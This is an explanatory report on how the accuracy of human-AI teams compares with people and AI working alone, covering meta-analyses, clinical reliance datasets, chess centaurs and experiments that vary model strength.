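# How the Accuracy of Human-AI Teams Changes as AI Becomes More Capable

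## What a human-AI team is and how its errors are counted

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that both contribute to one decision or piece of work, usually with the person making the final decision. Examples include a radiologist who reads a scan alongside a detection program, a judge who sees a computed risk score before ruling on bail, and a shop manager who asks a language model how much stock to order. Psychologists, physicians, lawyers and computer scientists study these teams because they cannot predict a team's accuracy from the accuracy of its two members alone. The person may accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, and may eventually stop checking the advice.

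The AI's capability is its accuracy on a given task when it works alone. The same model can be good at sorting skin lesions but poor at predicting who will commit another crime. As capability rises, it gets harder to say what the person adds, and the answer depends heavily on what the team is compared with.

### From clinical judgement to automation

Comparisons between experts and mechanical rules go back about a century. In a study that the Illinois parole board published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 3,000 offenders by tallying 21 factors, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They did slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and left many cases undecided.

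By 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl could collect about twenty such studies in a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction an expert weighed the evidence informally, and in statistical prediction someone applied an equation or a table to it. The statistical method did at least as well every time. Grove and Meehl (1996) later reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Of these, 64 favoured the mechanical method, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the clinician. In most of those 8, the clinicians had more information than the formula used. Grove and Meehl included only studies in which both methods had predicted the same cases. If clinicians could reserve judgement on some people while the formula had to cover everyone, the clinicians might have skipped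 the hard ones. Comparisons between people and AI also need to test both on the same cases.

Meehl did think experts should overrule a formula in one kind of case, when they know something decisive that the formula doesn't account for. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. But people also mistake ordinary cases for these "broken-leg" cases and overrule the formula when they shouldn't.

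Researchers in Meehl's tradition compared the person with the formula and asked which should decide. Grove and Meehl rejected professionals' reply that they use both, because if the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject. That is true, but it doesn't cover what the committee will do once it has seen the equation's prediction. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, examined that question. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* to mean over-reliance on automation, which can lead operators to monitor it badly, and *disuse* to mean neglect of automation, which they traced most often to false alarms.

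Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) measured misuse and disuse as rates in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. They saw a detector's verdict before they answered, and depending on the group it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. In companion experiments, students answered before they saw the verdict, and at the end chose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine a small reward. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people misuse an aid when its advice comes first and disuse it when the advice comes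 last. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because it compares an error rate on single photographs with one choice at the end of a session.

### Three results on the same cases

A proper study combines these two traditions and so needs three results: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, defines *augmentation* as the team doing better than the person alone, and *synergy* as the team doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. On average, it found augmentation but not synergy. Many papers call synergy complementarity.

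Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition for synergy as

L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)},

where L measures the error on a given set of cases. The minimum matters a great deal. If the AI is the weaker member, a team that beats the person has synergy automatically. If the AI is the stronger member, a team can improve a great deal on the person and still fall short of the AI. Better models put more tasks in that position, so the AI-alone result becomes more important as capability rises.

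A study cannot show synergy without a score for the AI working alone, however large the gain over people working alone. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) gave 130 people two puzzles that often draw wrong first answers, the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem. People without help scored 33% on average. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start scored 49%, and those who could first try alone and then consult it scored 67%. The last figure is clear augmentation. But participants consulted ChatGPT by clicking on ready-made prompts that gave accurate answers, so an AI working alone would presumably have scored close to 100%. Many participants made little use of this help. Those who had it from the start opened an average of 0.63 prompts, against 1.33 for those who tried alone first.

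*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports that all the earlier experiments in which AI explanations made teams more accurate had used an AI that was more accurate alone than both the person and the best team. The users in those experiments would have been even more accurate if they had always copied the AI's answer.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the evidence on courts under three separate questions: how well a risk score predicts, how it compares with human predictions, and how its advice changes what judges decide. Knowing that a score predicts well is little help in judging how it changes decisions. Dyevre concludes that AI aids have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

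Even when a study reports team, person-only and AI-only results, the person or AI working "alone" may have had other help. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports synergy in a stock-ordering experiment. People who worked with a language model scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the person-only and AI-only results, a gain of about 10%. But in the person-only and AI-only conditions, both the people and the language model had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm. The finding is therefore about adding a person to a language model when both have the algorithm, and it doesn't show how well people order stock without computer help.

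Synergy is also a narrow standard. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, two poor judges can achieve it by being slightly more accurate together than either is alone. Nobody can compute it until the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide which opinion to trust for a current patient. It also ignores the resources a team uses, so a tiny gain that doubles the time per case counts the same as a large one that takes no extra time.

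### Who answers when

The order in which the two members work determines what a researcher can count. The most informative arrangement, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, has the person answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment of this type in which participants made yes-or-no predictions about people from short profiles and rated their confidence both before and after the advice. Because each person answers the same case twice, a researcher can see every change of mind and whether it was for the better. But asking for a first answer may change the final one. People may stick to their first answer, or they may think harder, which is how Hussein Keke and colleagues explain their 67%. Results from this arrangement may therefore not apply to software that shows the advice from the start.

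When people see the AI's advice before they answer, there is no earlier answer to compare with. A researcher can still work out how often people err when the AI is right and when it is wrong, as Dzindolet and colleagues did. But the researcher can't tell, for any one photograph, whether the detector misled the student or the student would have missed the soldier anyway. Some of the 0.27 probably comes from soldiers the students would have missed anyway. Testing a separate group of people without the AI helps, but it gives only averages.

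Routing means sending each case either to the AI or to a person, usually based on the AI's confidence. Only one of them judges each case, so the person has no AI advice to accept or reject. A researcher can measure the accuracy of the whole system and of each member on its own share of cases. Comparing the two members' accuracies would break Grove and Meehl's rule about using the same cases, because a sensible router sends the hard ones to people. To judge the routing, the researcher needs both members' answers on every case, at least in a test set.

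In another arrangement, the AI does the work and a person approves it or sends it back. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) lists this as AI acting as decision-maker under human supervision. Researchers can count how many of the AI's errors the supervisor catches and how much good work the supervisor sends back. They can't tell how well the supervisor would do the task alone unless the supervisor also does it from scratch.

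A person and an AI can also work as peers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a version in which the two answer independently, any answer they agree on is final, and a second person breaks ties. Researchers can take both solo results directly from the working records, because the first person and the AI each answer every case without seeing the other's view.

### One hundred cases

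Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Alone, the person is right on 80 and the AI on 90. The person then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. The person adopts the AI's answer in 12 of the 16 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 3 of the 6 cases where only the person is right.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Team right | Team wrong | Type of error |
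|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 74 | 74 | 0 | none |
| Only the AI | 16 | 12 | 4 | under-reliance |
| Only the person | 6 | 3 | 3 | over-reliance |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 4 | neither could avoid it |
| Total | 100 | 89 | 11 | |

The team is right on 89 cases, nine more than the person alone and one fewer than the AI alone, so there is augmentation but no synergy. In 4 of the team's 11 errors, neither the person nor the AI had the right answer. Another 4 are *under-reliance*, rejecting or discounting the AI when it is right, and 3 are *over-reliance*, following the AI when it is wrong. If the person had picked the right answer whenever one of the two had it, the team would have been right on 96 cases. This ceiling is higher when the two share fewer mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 2 cases (0.2 × 0.1 × 100), and the ceiling would be 98.

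The team's score is the AI's 90, plus one for each time the person rightly overrules it, minus one for each time the person wrongly does, which gives 90 + 3 − 4 = 89. The team beats the AI only if the right overrulings outnumber the wrong ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this condition *human correction* in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They prove that it is necessary and sufficient for synergy when the AI is more accurate than the person and the team always keeps an answer on which both agree. In Meehl's terms, the person spotted 3 of the 6 broken legs in the 100 cases and imagined 4 others. If the person had spotted 5 and still imagined 4, the team would have scored 91 and achieved synergy.

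Counting only one type of error is a poor way to judge a team's accuracy. In the same example, someone who copied the AI every time would make 6 errors of over-reliance, compared with the team's 3, but would still score 90, one more than the team.

Real records include cases that the table leaves out. People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI agreed on, so Campagner and colleagues count eight patterns, one for each combination of right and wrong in the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer. Among 288 decisions on spinal X-rays, orthopaedists ended up right 10 times when they and the AI had both been wrong, and wrong 16 times when both had been right. In tasks with more than two possible answers, a team can also settle on an answer that neither member proposed.

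One kind of reliance error can also be much more common than the other. In the same collection, radiologists made 1,548 decisions on knee scans with a simulated AI. Only the AI was right in 284 of these, and the radiologists switched to its answer in 46, leaving 238 errors of under-reliance. Only the radiologist was right in 223, and they kept their answer in 202, leaving 21 errors of over-reliance. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77%, compared with 80% for the AI.

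Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. These also show more under-reliance than over-reliance. On average, only the AI was right in 21% of cases, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those. Only the person was right in 13%, and people kept their answer in 80% of those. That comes to about 14 errors of under-reliance and fewer than 3 of over-reliance per 100 cases. The imaginary person who took the AI's advice in 12 cases out of 16 accepted it much more often than most people in these experiments did.

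## When a team beats its better member

The imaginary person who judged 100 cases with an AI's help got one fewer right than the AI alone. Real teams usually do worse than their better member too. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers. These described 106 experiments and supplied 370 comparisons.

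### The 2024 meta-analysis

The experiments scored performance in different units, such as the percentage of correct answers or the error in an estimate. To average them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison to Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations:

g = J × (M_team − M_baseline) / S

M is an average score, S is the pooled standard deviation of scores in the two groups, and J is a correction for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the gap. With 20 people in each group, J is about 0.98. A positive g means the team did better. By convention, researchers call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

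The teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score 6.4 points above the unaided person and 2.3 points below the better member. If only measured performance mattered, giving the whole task to the better member would have worked better on average.

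These averages combine cases where the person was better than the AI with cases where the AI was better. When the person was better, teams beat both members, with a synergy (the gain over the better member) of g = +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone, with a synergy of −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37). But augmentation, the gain over the unaided person, was larger when the AI was better. It was +0.74, compared with +0.46 when the person was better, where augmentation equals synergy because the person is the better member.

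One set of experiments shows the contrast well because the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same across tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel review task, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the team was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. On the bird task, the team was more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI, and Malone gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiments didn't test it.

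The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the g against the better member was −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two is statistically significant, but the gain for creative tasks is not, and it comes from only 34 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit teams because it involves both ideas and a lot of routine filling-in, which different members can do. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance. Their average g was +0.22 (−0.42 to 0.87), an interval too wide to show whether these teams did better or worse than their better member.

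Showing people how confident the AI is or why it gave its answer made no significant difference to synergy on average, though many designers hope to improve teams this way.

The results varied greatly. I², the percentage of the variation that reflects real differences between studies and not chance, was 97.7% for synergy, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular team. The average also reflects the kind of team that researchers chose to study. About 85% of the comparisons came from decision tasks, and in more than 95% of the systems the person had the final say. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, where a team might be most useful. Publication bias is less of a concern, because journals would presumably prefer to publish successes, which would push the average up.

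### Newer models and more practice

The experiments end in June 2023, and most used older kinds of AI rather than the language models people consult today. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been a sign that the shortfall was disappearing.

Newer evidence doesn't support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, read and extract data from experiments with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first meta-analysis. Teams did better than people alone, with a g of +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than their better member, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). When 8 outlying experiments out of 54 were removed, the shortfall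 shrank to −0.20 but was still significant.

The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 doesn't show that teams are getting worse, because the intervals overlap and the two analyses cover different tasks and systems. The second figure also uses only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons (about 9%) that included a score for the AI alone. The agents accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models were probably old by the time the results came out.

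The agents may also have made mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, and a second agent, built on another company's model, checked further samples. The second agent agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and the disagreements were over papers it couldn't open. When it checked the means, standard deviations and sample sizes from 30 papers, it found no errors. These results are reassuring, but the samples were small.

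Some researchers attribute part of the shortfall to the experiments, which usually gave participants little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with such feedback. Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but the evidence for a difference was weak. Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, the gap was larger, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. People may need feedback to find out when a convincing explanation is wrong.

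No study in the collection varied feedback experimentally, so these differences could come from other features of the studies that offered it. In three datasets that recorded every case, Berger, Burton and colleagues found that people with informative cues learned over time to side with a better AI. If that is all they learn, the team's accuracy will approach the AI's but not exceed it, because exceeding it requires learning which of the AI's answers are wrong.

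Reports of synergy with newer models sometimes use the word for a gain over the person working alone, which is augmentation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), for example, uses it for a rise of 16 to 24 percentage points in people's scores when they worked with AI. The gains persisted with a weak model that scored below the typical unaided person, and in that case they do amount to synergy.

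### The ceiling on a team's accuracy

In the 100-case example the ceiling was 96, the number of cases where at least one member had the right answer. These are all the cases where the AI is right, plus those where only the person is. So, for a team that always settles on one of the two answers,

best possible team accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases where only the person is right.

The last term is the most that a person can add to the AI's accuracy. It can't exceed the AI's error rate, so a person can add at most 10 percentage points to an AI that is right 90% of the time, and at most 1 to an AI that is right 99% of the time. It is usually smaller, because people also get some of the AI's hard cases wrong, especially when overlap is high, meaning that the person has much of the AI's evidence.

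Now the imaginary person gets a better AI, which is right on 96 of the 100 cases instead of 90. Working alone, the person is still right on 80. They still adopt the AI's answer in three quarters of the cases where only the AI is right, and keep their own in half of the cases where only they are right.

| Who is right at first | Cases, AI right on 90 | Team errors | Cases, AI right on 96 | Team errors |
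|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 74 | 0 | 78 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 16 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Only the person | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 11 | 100 | 7.5 |

With the new AI, the team's errors fall from 11 to 7.5, and its lead over the unaided person grows from 9 cases to 12.5. But the AI alone makes only 4 errors, so the team now trails it by 3.5 cases instead of 1. The most the team could get right rises from 96 cases to 98, but the most the person could add to the AI's score shrinks from 6 cases to 2. The person also could wrongly reject correct advice in 18 cases instead of 16.

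This makes synergy much harder to reach. With the first AI, a person who kept half of the answers that only they got right could beat the AI by rejecting fewer than 19% of the answers that only it got right. With the second, they would have to reject fewer than 6%. Even if they kept all of the answers that only they got right, they would have to reject fewer than one in nine. People may change their habits in either direction when they get a better AI, which would change these figures.

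The same arithmetic explains much of the contrast between hotel reviews and birds. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, which the accuracy figures alone can't confirm, then only the AI was right on about 33% of the hotel reviews and only the person on 15%. For the birds, only the AI was right on 14% and only the person on 22%. Suppose that on both tasks, a person adopts the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own in 75% of the cases where only they are right. They would score about 71% on the reviews, below the AI alone, and 84% on the birds, above both the AI and the person alone. So a team can go from scoring below its better member to scoring above it without anyone getting better at judging when to trust the AI. The real teams scored 69% and 90%, so the participants may also have judged better with birds, as Vaccaro and colleagues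 suggest, but better judgment would explain only part of the difference.

### Human correction in seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues worked out what a team must do to achieve synergy. They describe eight reliance patterns, each written as three digits that show, in order, whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right (1) or wrong (0).

| Pattern | What happened |
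|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final answer |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the person ended up right |
| 010 | The person kept a wrong answer against a right AI (under-reliance) |
| 011 | The person adopted the AI's right answer |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one (over-reliance) |
| 101 | The person rightly overruled the AI |
| 110 | Both were right, but the person ended up wrong |
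| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final answer |

Subtracting one member's right answers from the team's leaves only the patterns in which they differ. Using each pattern's digits for the number of cases that follow it,

team − AI = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

team − person = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110).

If the team always keeps any answer both members agree on, the second bracket is zero in each line. Synergy then requires the person to overrule the AI rightly more often than wrongly (101 > 010), which is human correction. It also requires the AI to correct the person more often than it misleads them (011 > 100), which Campagner and colleagues call algorithmic correction. They prove that, for such a team, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for synergy.

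The equations also show why human correction is enough on its own when the AI is the more accurate member. Cases where only the AI is right then outnumber cases where only the person is, so 010 + 011 is larger than 100 + 101. Rearranging gives 011 − 100 > 101 − 010, so if the second difference is positive, the first must be too. When the person is more accurate, algorithmic correction is enough for the same reason.

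The theorem follows from counting, so it holds for any task and however people think. A hospital can use it to decide what to count, but not to work out how to get doctors to overrule the AI at the right moments.

Campagner and colleagues applied their counts to seven datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In the knee study, the clinicians were 12 radiologists. In the heart study, 21 medical professionals read electrocardiograms (ECGs). Seven orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays. Three of the four endoscopy studies drew on a pool of 274 clinicians, and in the fourth, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel.

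| Dataset | Person | AI | Team | AI rightly overruled (101) | Under-reliance (010) | Over-reliance (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | 21 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | 61 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | 5 |
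| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | 141 |
| Endoscopy, bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | 540 |

The last three teams, in which the person was the better member, achieved synergy, and the first four, in which the AI was better, didn't. This matches the split in the meta-analysis. The first four also lacked human correction, as the theorem requires.

Across the four failures, clinicians rarely dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one (over-reliance). They more often rejected the AI's right answer and stayed wrong (under-reliance). They gave up between 9% and 15% of the right answers that only they had, and rejected between 59% and 84% of those that only the AI had. Under-reliance outnumbered over-reliance by about eleven to one in the knee study, about nine to one in the ECG and bleeding studies, and nearly six to one in the lesion study. These results don't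 fit Campagner and colleagues' reading of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. If that were the problem, over-reliance should have been common.

Even if these clinicians had never given up a right answer, only the lesion team would have beaten its AI. In the other three studies, clinicians would still have overruled the AI wrongly more often than rightly, by 238 to 223 in the knee study, 102 to 83 in the ECG study and 649 to 485 in the bleeding study. By contrast, the dataset of endoscopists judging bowel growths is the only one with more over-reliance (540 cases) than under-reliance (251), and that team beat both the endoscopists alone and the AI alone by more than 3 points.

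A strong AI does make synergy harder in these data, but the reason seems to be how often each member is right when the other is wrong. The lesion and colitis studies drew on the same pool of clinicians, who in both studies rejected the AI's answer in 66% of the cases where only the AI was right. Where only the clinicians were right, they gave up their answer in 15% of lesion cases and 22% of colitis cases, so they handled disagreements slightly worse in the colitis study. The colitis team still achieved synergy because the clinicians had more cases where only they were right. Only the AI was right on 534 lesion cases and only the clinician on 397, while for colitis the numbers were 519 and 635.

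In the colitis study, a second look may have contributed as much to the team's gain as the AI's advice did. The team had 70 more right answers than the clinicians alone, and 37 of these came from the second bracket in the equations, mostly cases where the clinician and the AI had both been wrong and the clinician then found the right answer.

The studies' design may also have encouraged under-reliance, because the clinicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and the two with real systems, on spinal X-rays and bowel growths, both achieved synergy, but there are too few datasets to tell whether this difference matters. The kind of trap Campagner and colleagues describe may well exist where people see the AI's answer first or use it every day for years, but the four failures they report aren't evidence for it.

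### When chess engines overtook their partners

Chess players have teamed up with strong programs for longer than most professionals have. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players could consult a chess engine during the game. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human-engine pairs, known as centaurs, consistently took first place in eight open tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Engines were already stronger than the best human players by then, so these teams achieved synergy when the AI was the better member, which most teams in the meta-analysis failed to do.

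The advantage didn't last. In a tournament of the same type in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur third. A single tournament is weak evidence, but correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider a move and may use engines, provides similar evidence. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had 12 more wins than losses. A few years before Edwards won his title, he could still prepare strong moves that engines had missed. Since engines based on neural networks arrived, strong tournaments have regularly ended with every game drawn.

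Those draws show that people with similar engines can rarely outplay each other, which is what one would expect if people now add very little to the choice of moves. But the draws are not a direct comparison between a person with an engine and the engine alone, and perfect play by both sides may lead to a draw anyway.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, describe a human player paired with a strong chess engine as an "asymmetric error channel", because the player has fewer and fewer chances to improve the engine's move but as many chances as ever to spoil it. They also cite tournament evidence that once engines were strong, players' ordinary chess skill predicted results less well, while skill at choosing and tuning engines mattered more. People could still contribute, but they did so before the game or between moves.

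Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated teams to test how much more synergy was possible. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a third program, the manager, chose between them. In the first experiment the partners were about equally good, scoring 0.40 and 0.35 alone, where 1 means winning every game and a draw counts as half a win. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored between 0.48 and 0.50. That engine would have scored 0.94 playing alone at its strongest setting, but its knowledge of chess was of limited use in deciding which partner to follow. With a manager that had learned from game results when to favour each partner, the team scored 0.54, although that manager had no access to the moves they proposed.

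Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with increasingly strong versions. Both managers still achieved some synergy at the first step and none after that. But an "oracle" manager, which could play out the rest of the game after each proposed move, still found considerable gains even in the most unequal teams. No real player could use this method, because it requires knowing exactly how the opponent will reply. The oracle picked the weaker partner's move sparingly, which suggests that most of the possible gain lay in a few important decisions that the other managers couldn't identify.

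## What a stronger model does to the team's accuracy

In their chess simulations, Shoresh and Loewenstein swapped one engine for stronger versions and changed nothing else. Most experiments with people test a single AI, so comparing studies mixes the effect of a better model with differences in the task, the interface and the participants. But in a few experiments, researchers have randomly assigned people to different models on the same task, which shows how much of the gap between two models remains when people use them.

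### Two models on the same questions

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a common test of language models. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics, and moral judgements about short scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned online participants one of two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and paid them a small bonus for each right answer. After filtering, they had answers from 643 people. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot. On those nine, some people could use the chatbot from the start and others had to give their own answer first. To score the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full text of every question 50 times.

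The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Where it shows two figures, the first is for people who went straight to the chatbot and the second is for people who answered before consulting it.

| Subject | Person (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o | Person with GPT-4o | Person (Llama group) | Llama | Person with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 / 90 | 81 | 88 | 86 / 90 |
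| High-school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 / 73 | 45 | 64 | 62 / 64 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 / 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 / 48 |
| Physics | 55 | 97 | 84 / 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 / 73 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 / 78 | 79 | 49 | 72 / 74 |

Working alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama on average. People using GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than people using Llama when they went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points more accurate when they answered first. The gap between the teams was therefore between a fifth and a little over a third of the gap between the models. In an early pilot, people did about equally well with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version, but with only 100 participants the pilot may have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

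The accuracy gap between GPT-4o and Llama shrank when people used them. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o lost about 10 points and Llama gained between 6 and 9. People with GPT-4o beat people alone in every subject but did worse than GPT-4o alone in all except the moral scenarios, so this was mostly augmentation without synergy. People with Llama matched or slightly beat Llama alone in most of the mathematics and physics, but none of those leads is statistically significant. On the moral scenarios, they did worse than people alone, though that difference isn't significant either.

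People lost accuracy with GPT-4o mostly because they never received its right answers, not because they rejected them. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. In most of the conversations, the person's first message was not a close rephrasing of the question, and people often left out something essential, such as a number in a mathematics problem. When GPT-4o never gave the right answer, the error can't be called under-reliance, because the person had no correct advice to reject. The loss is also partly a result of the study's design. Participants couldn't paste the question into the chat, because Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone with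 a question in their head. People who can paste would probably lose less accuracy.

Conversation could also help. People sometimes found the right answer to questions that the model, working alone, got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In the others, people corrected the mistake themselves, which happened more with Llama. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* also reports that people who could converse with an AI gained even on questions it couldn't solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI gave advice but people couldn't converse with it, they gained nothing on the questions it got wrong.

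How researchers prompt a model also affects its score, and therefore whether the team seems to outperform it. GPT-4o scored about 74% on elementary mathematics when it had to reply with a single letter, as many published benchmarks require, and 99% when it could answer freely. People working with GPT-4o scored about 91%, which looks like synergy when compared with the single-letter score but is 8 points below the free-answer score.

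### Thirteen models and one grade

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested 13 language models, ranging from Llama-2 to GPT-5. Merali randomly gave each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of these models or no AI. They did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as evaluating a supplier's contract or analysing an experiment. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. For the analytical and writing tasks, they also graded what the models produced on their own.

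When the models worked alone, their grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models scored above 6. People alone averaged 3.52. People with an AI averaged about 4.3, and the strength of the model made no detectable difference to their grades (p ≈ 0.85). Teams with the weakest models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, therefore clearly did better than either the person or the model alone, while teams with the strongest models scored more than a point and a half lower than those models did alone.

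Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is slightly better than their own work, and that they pull much better drafts down towards their own level. In a summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali adds that the experiment wasn't designed to test why this happens. Several other explanations seem just as plausible. As on ChatBench, people may have asked the model for only parts of the task or described it badly, while the model working alone received the full instructions. They may also have stopped early, because each task paid $15, plus another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, with nothing extra for a 6 or 7. People may also try less hard with a better AI, as recruiters did in another experiment that randomised the AI's quality.

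With better models, people did work of the same standard in less time. They finished about 8% faster for each year by which the model was newer. A manager who looked only at grades would therefore see no improvement from the newer models.

The flat line is also not a general rule. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier experiment with the same design, gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none. For every tenfold increase in training compute, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Perhaps more of the model's improvement reached the final product because translators can check each sentence of a draft against the original, which may make it easier to see that a good draft needs no changes.

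The general ability of more recent models also doesn't fully predict how good they are as partners. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scores 17 models on teamwork, and a public index of general capability accounts for 85% of the variance in those scores. But Gemini 4 Argon scores 11 points higher as a teammate than Claude Fable 5.1, even though the two are within a point of each other on the index. A benchmark is therefore useful for choosing between a strong and a weak model, but a poor guide for choosing between two strong ones. Even the teamwork score doesn't measure how accurate a given person will become with the model.

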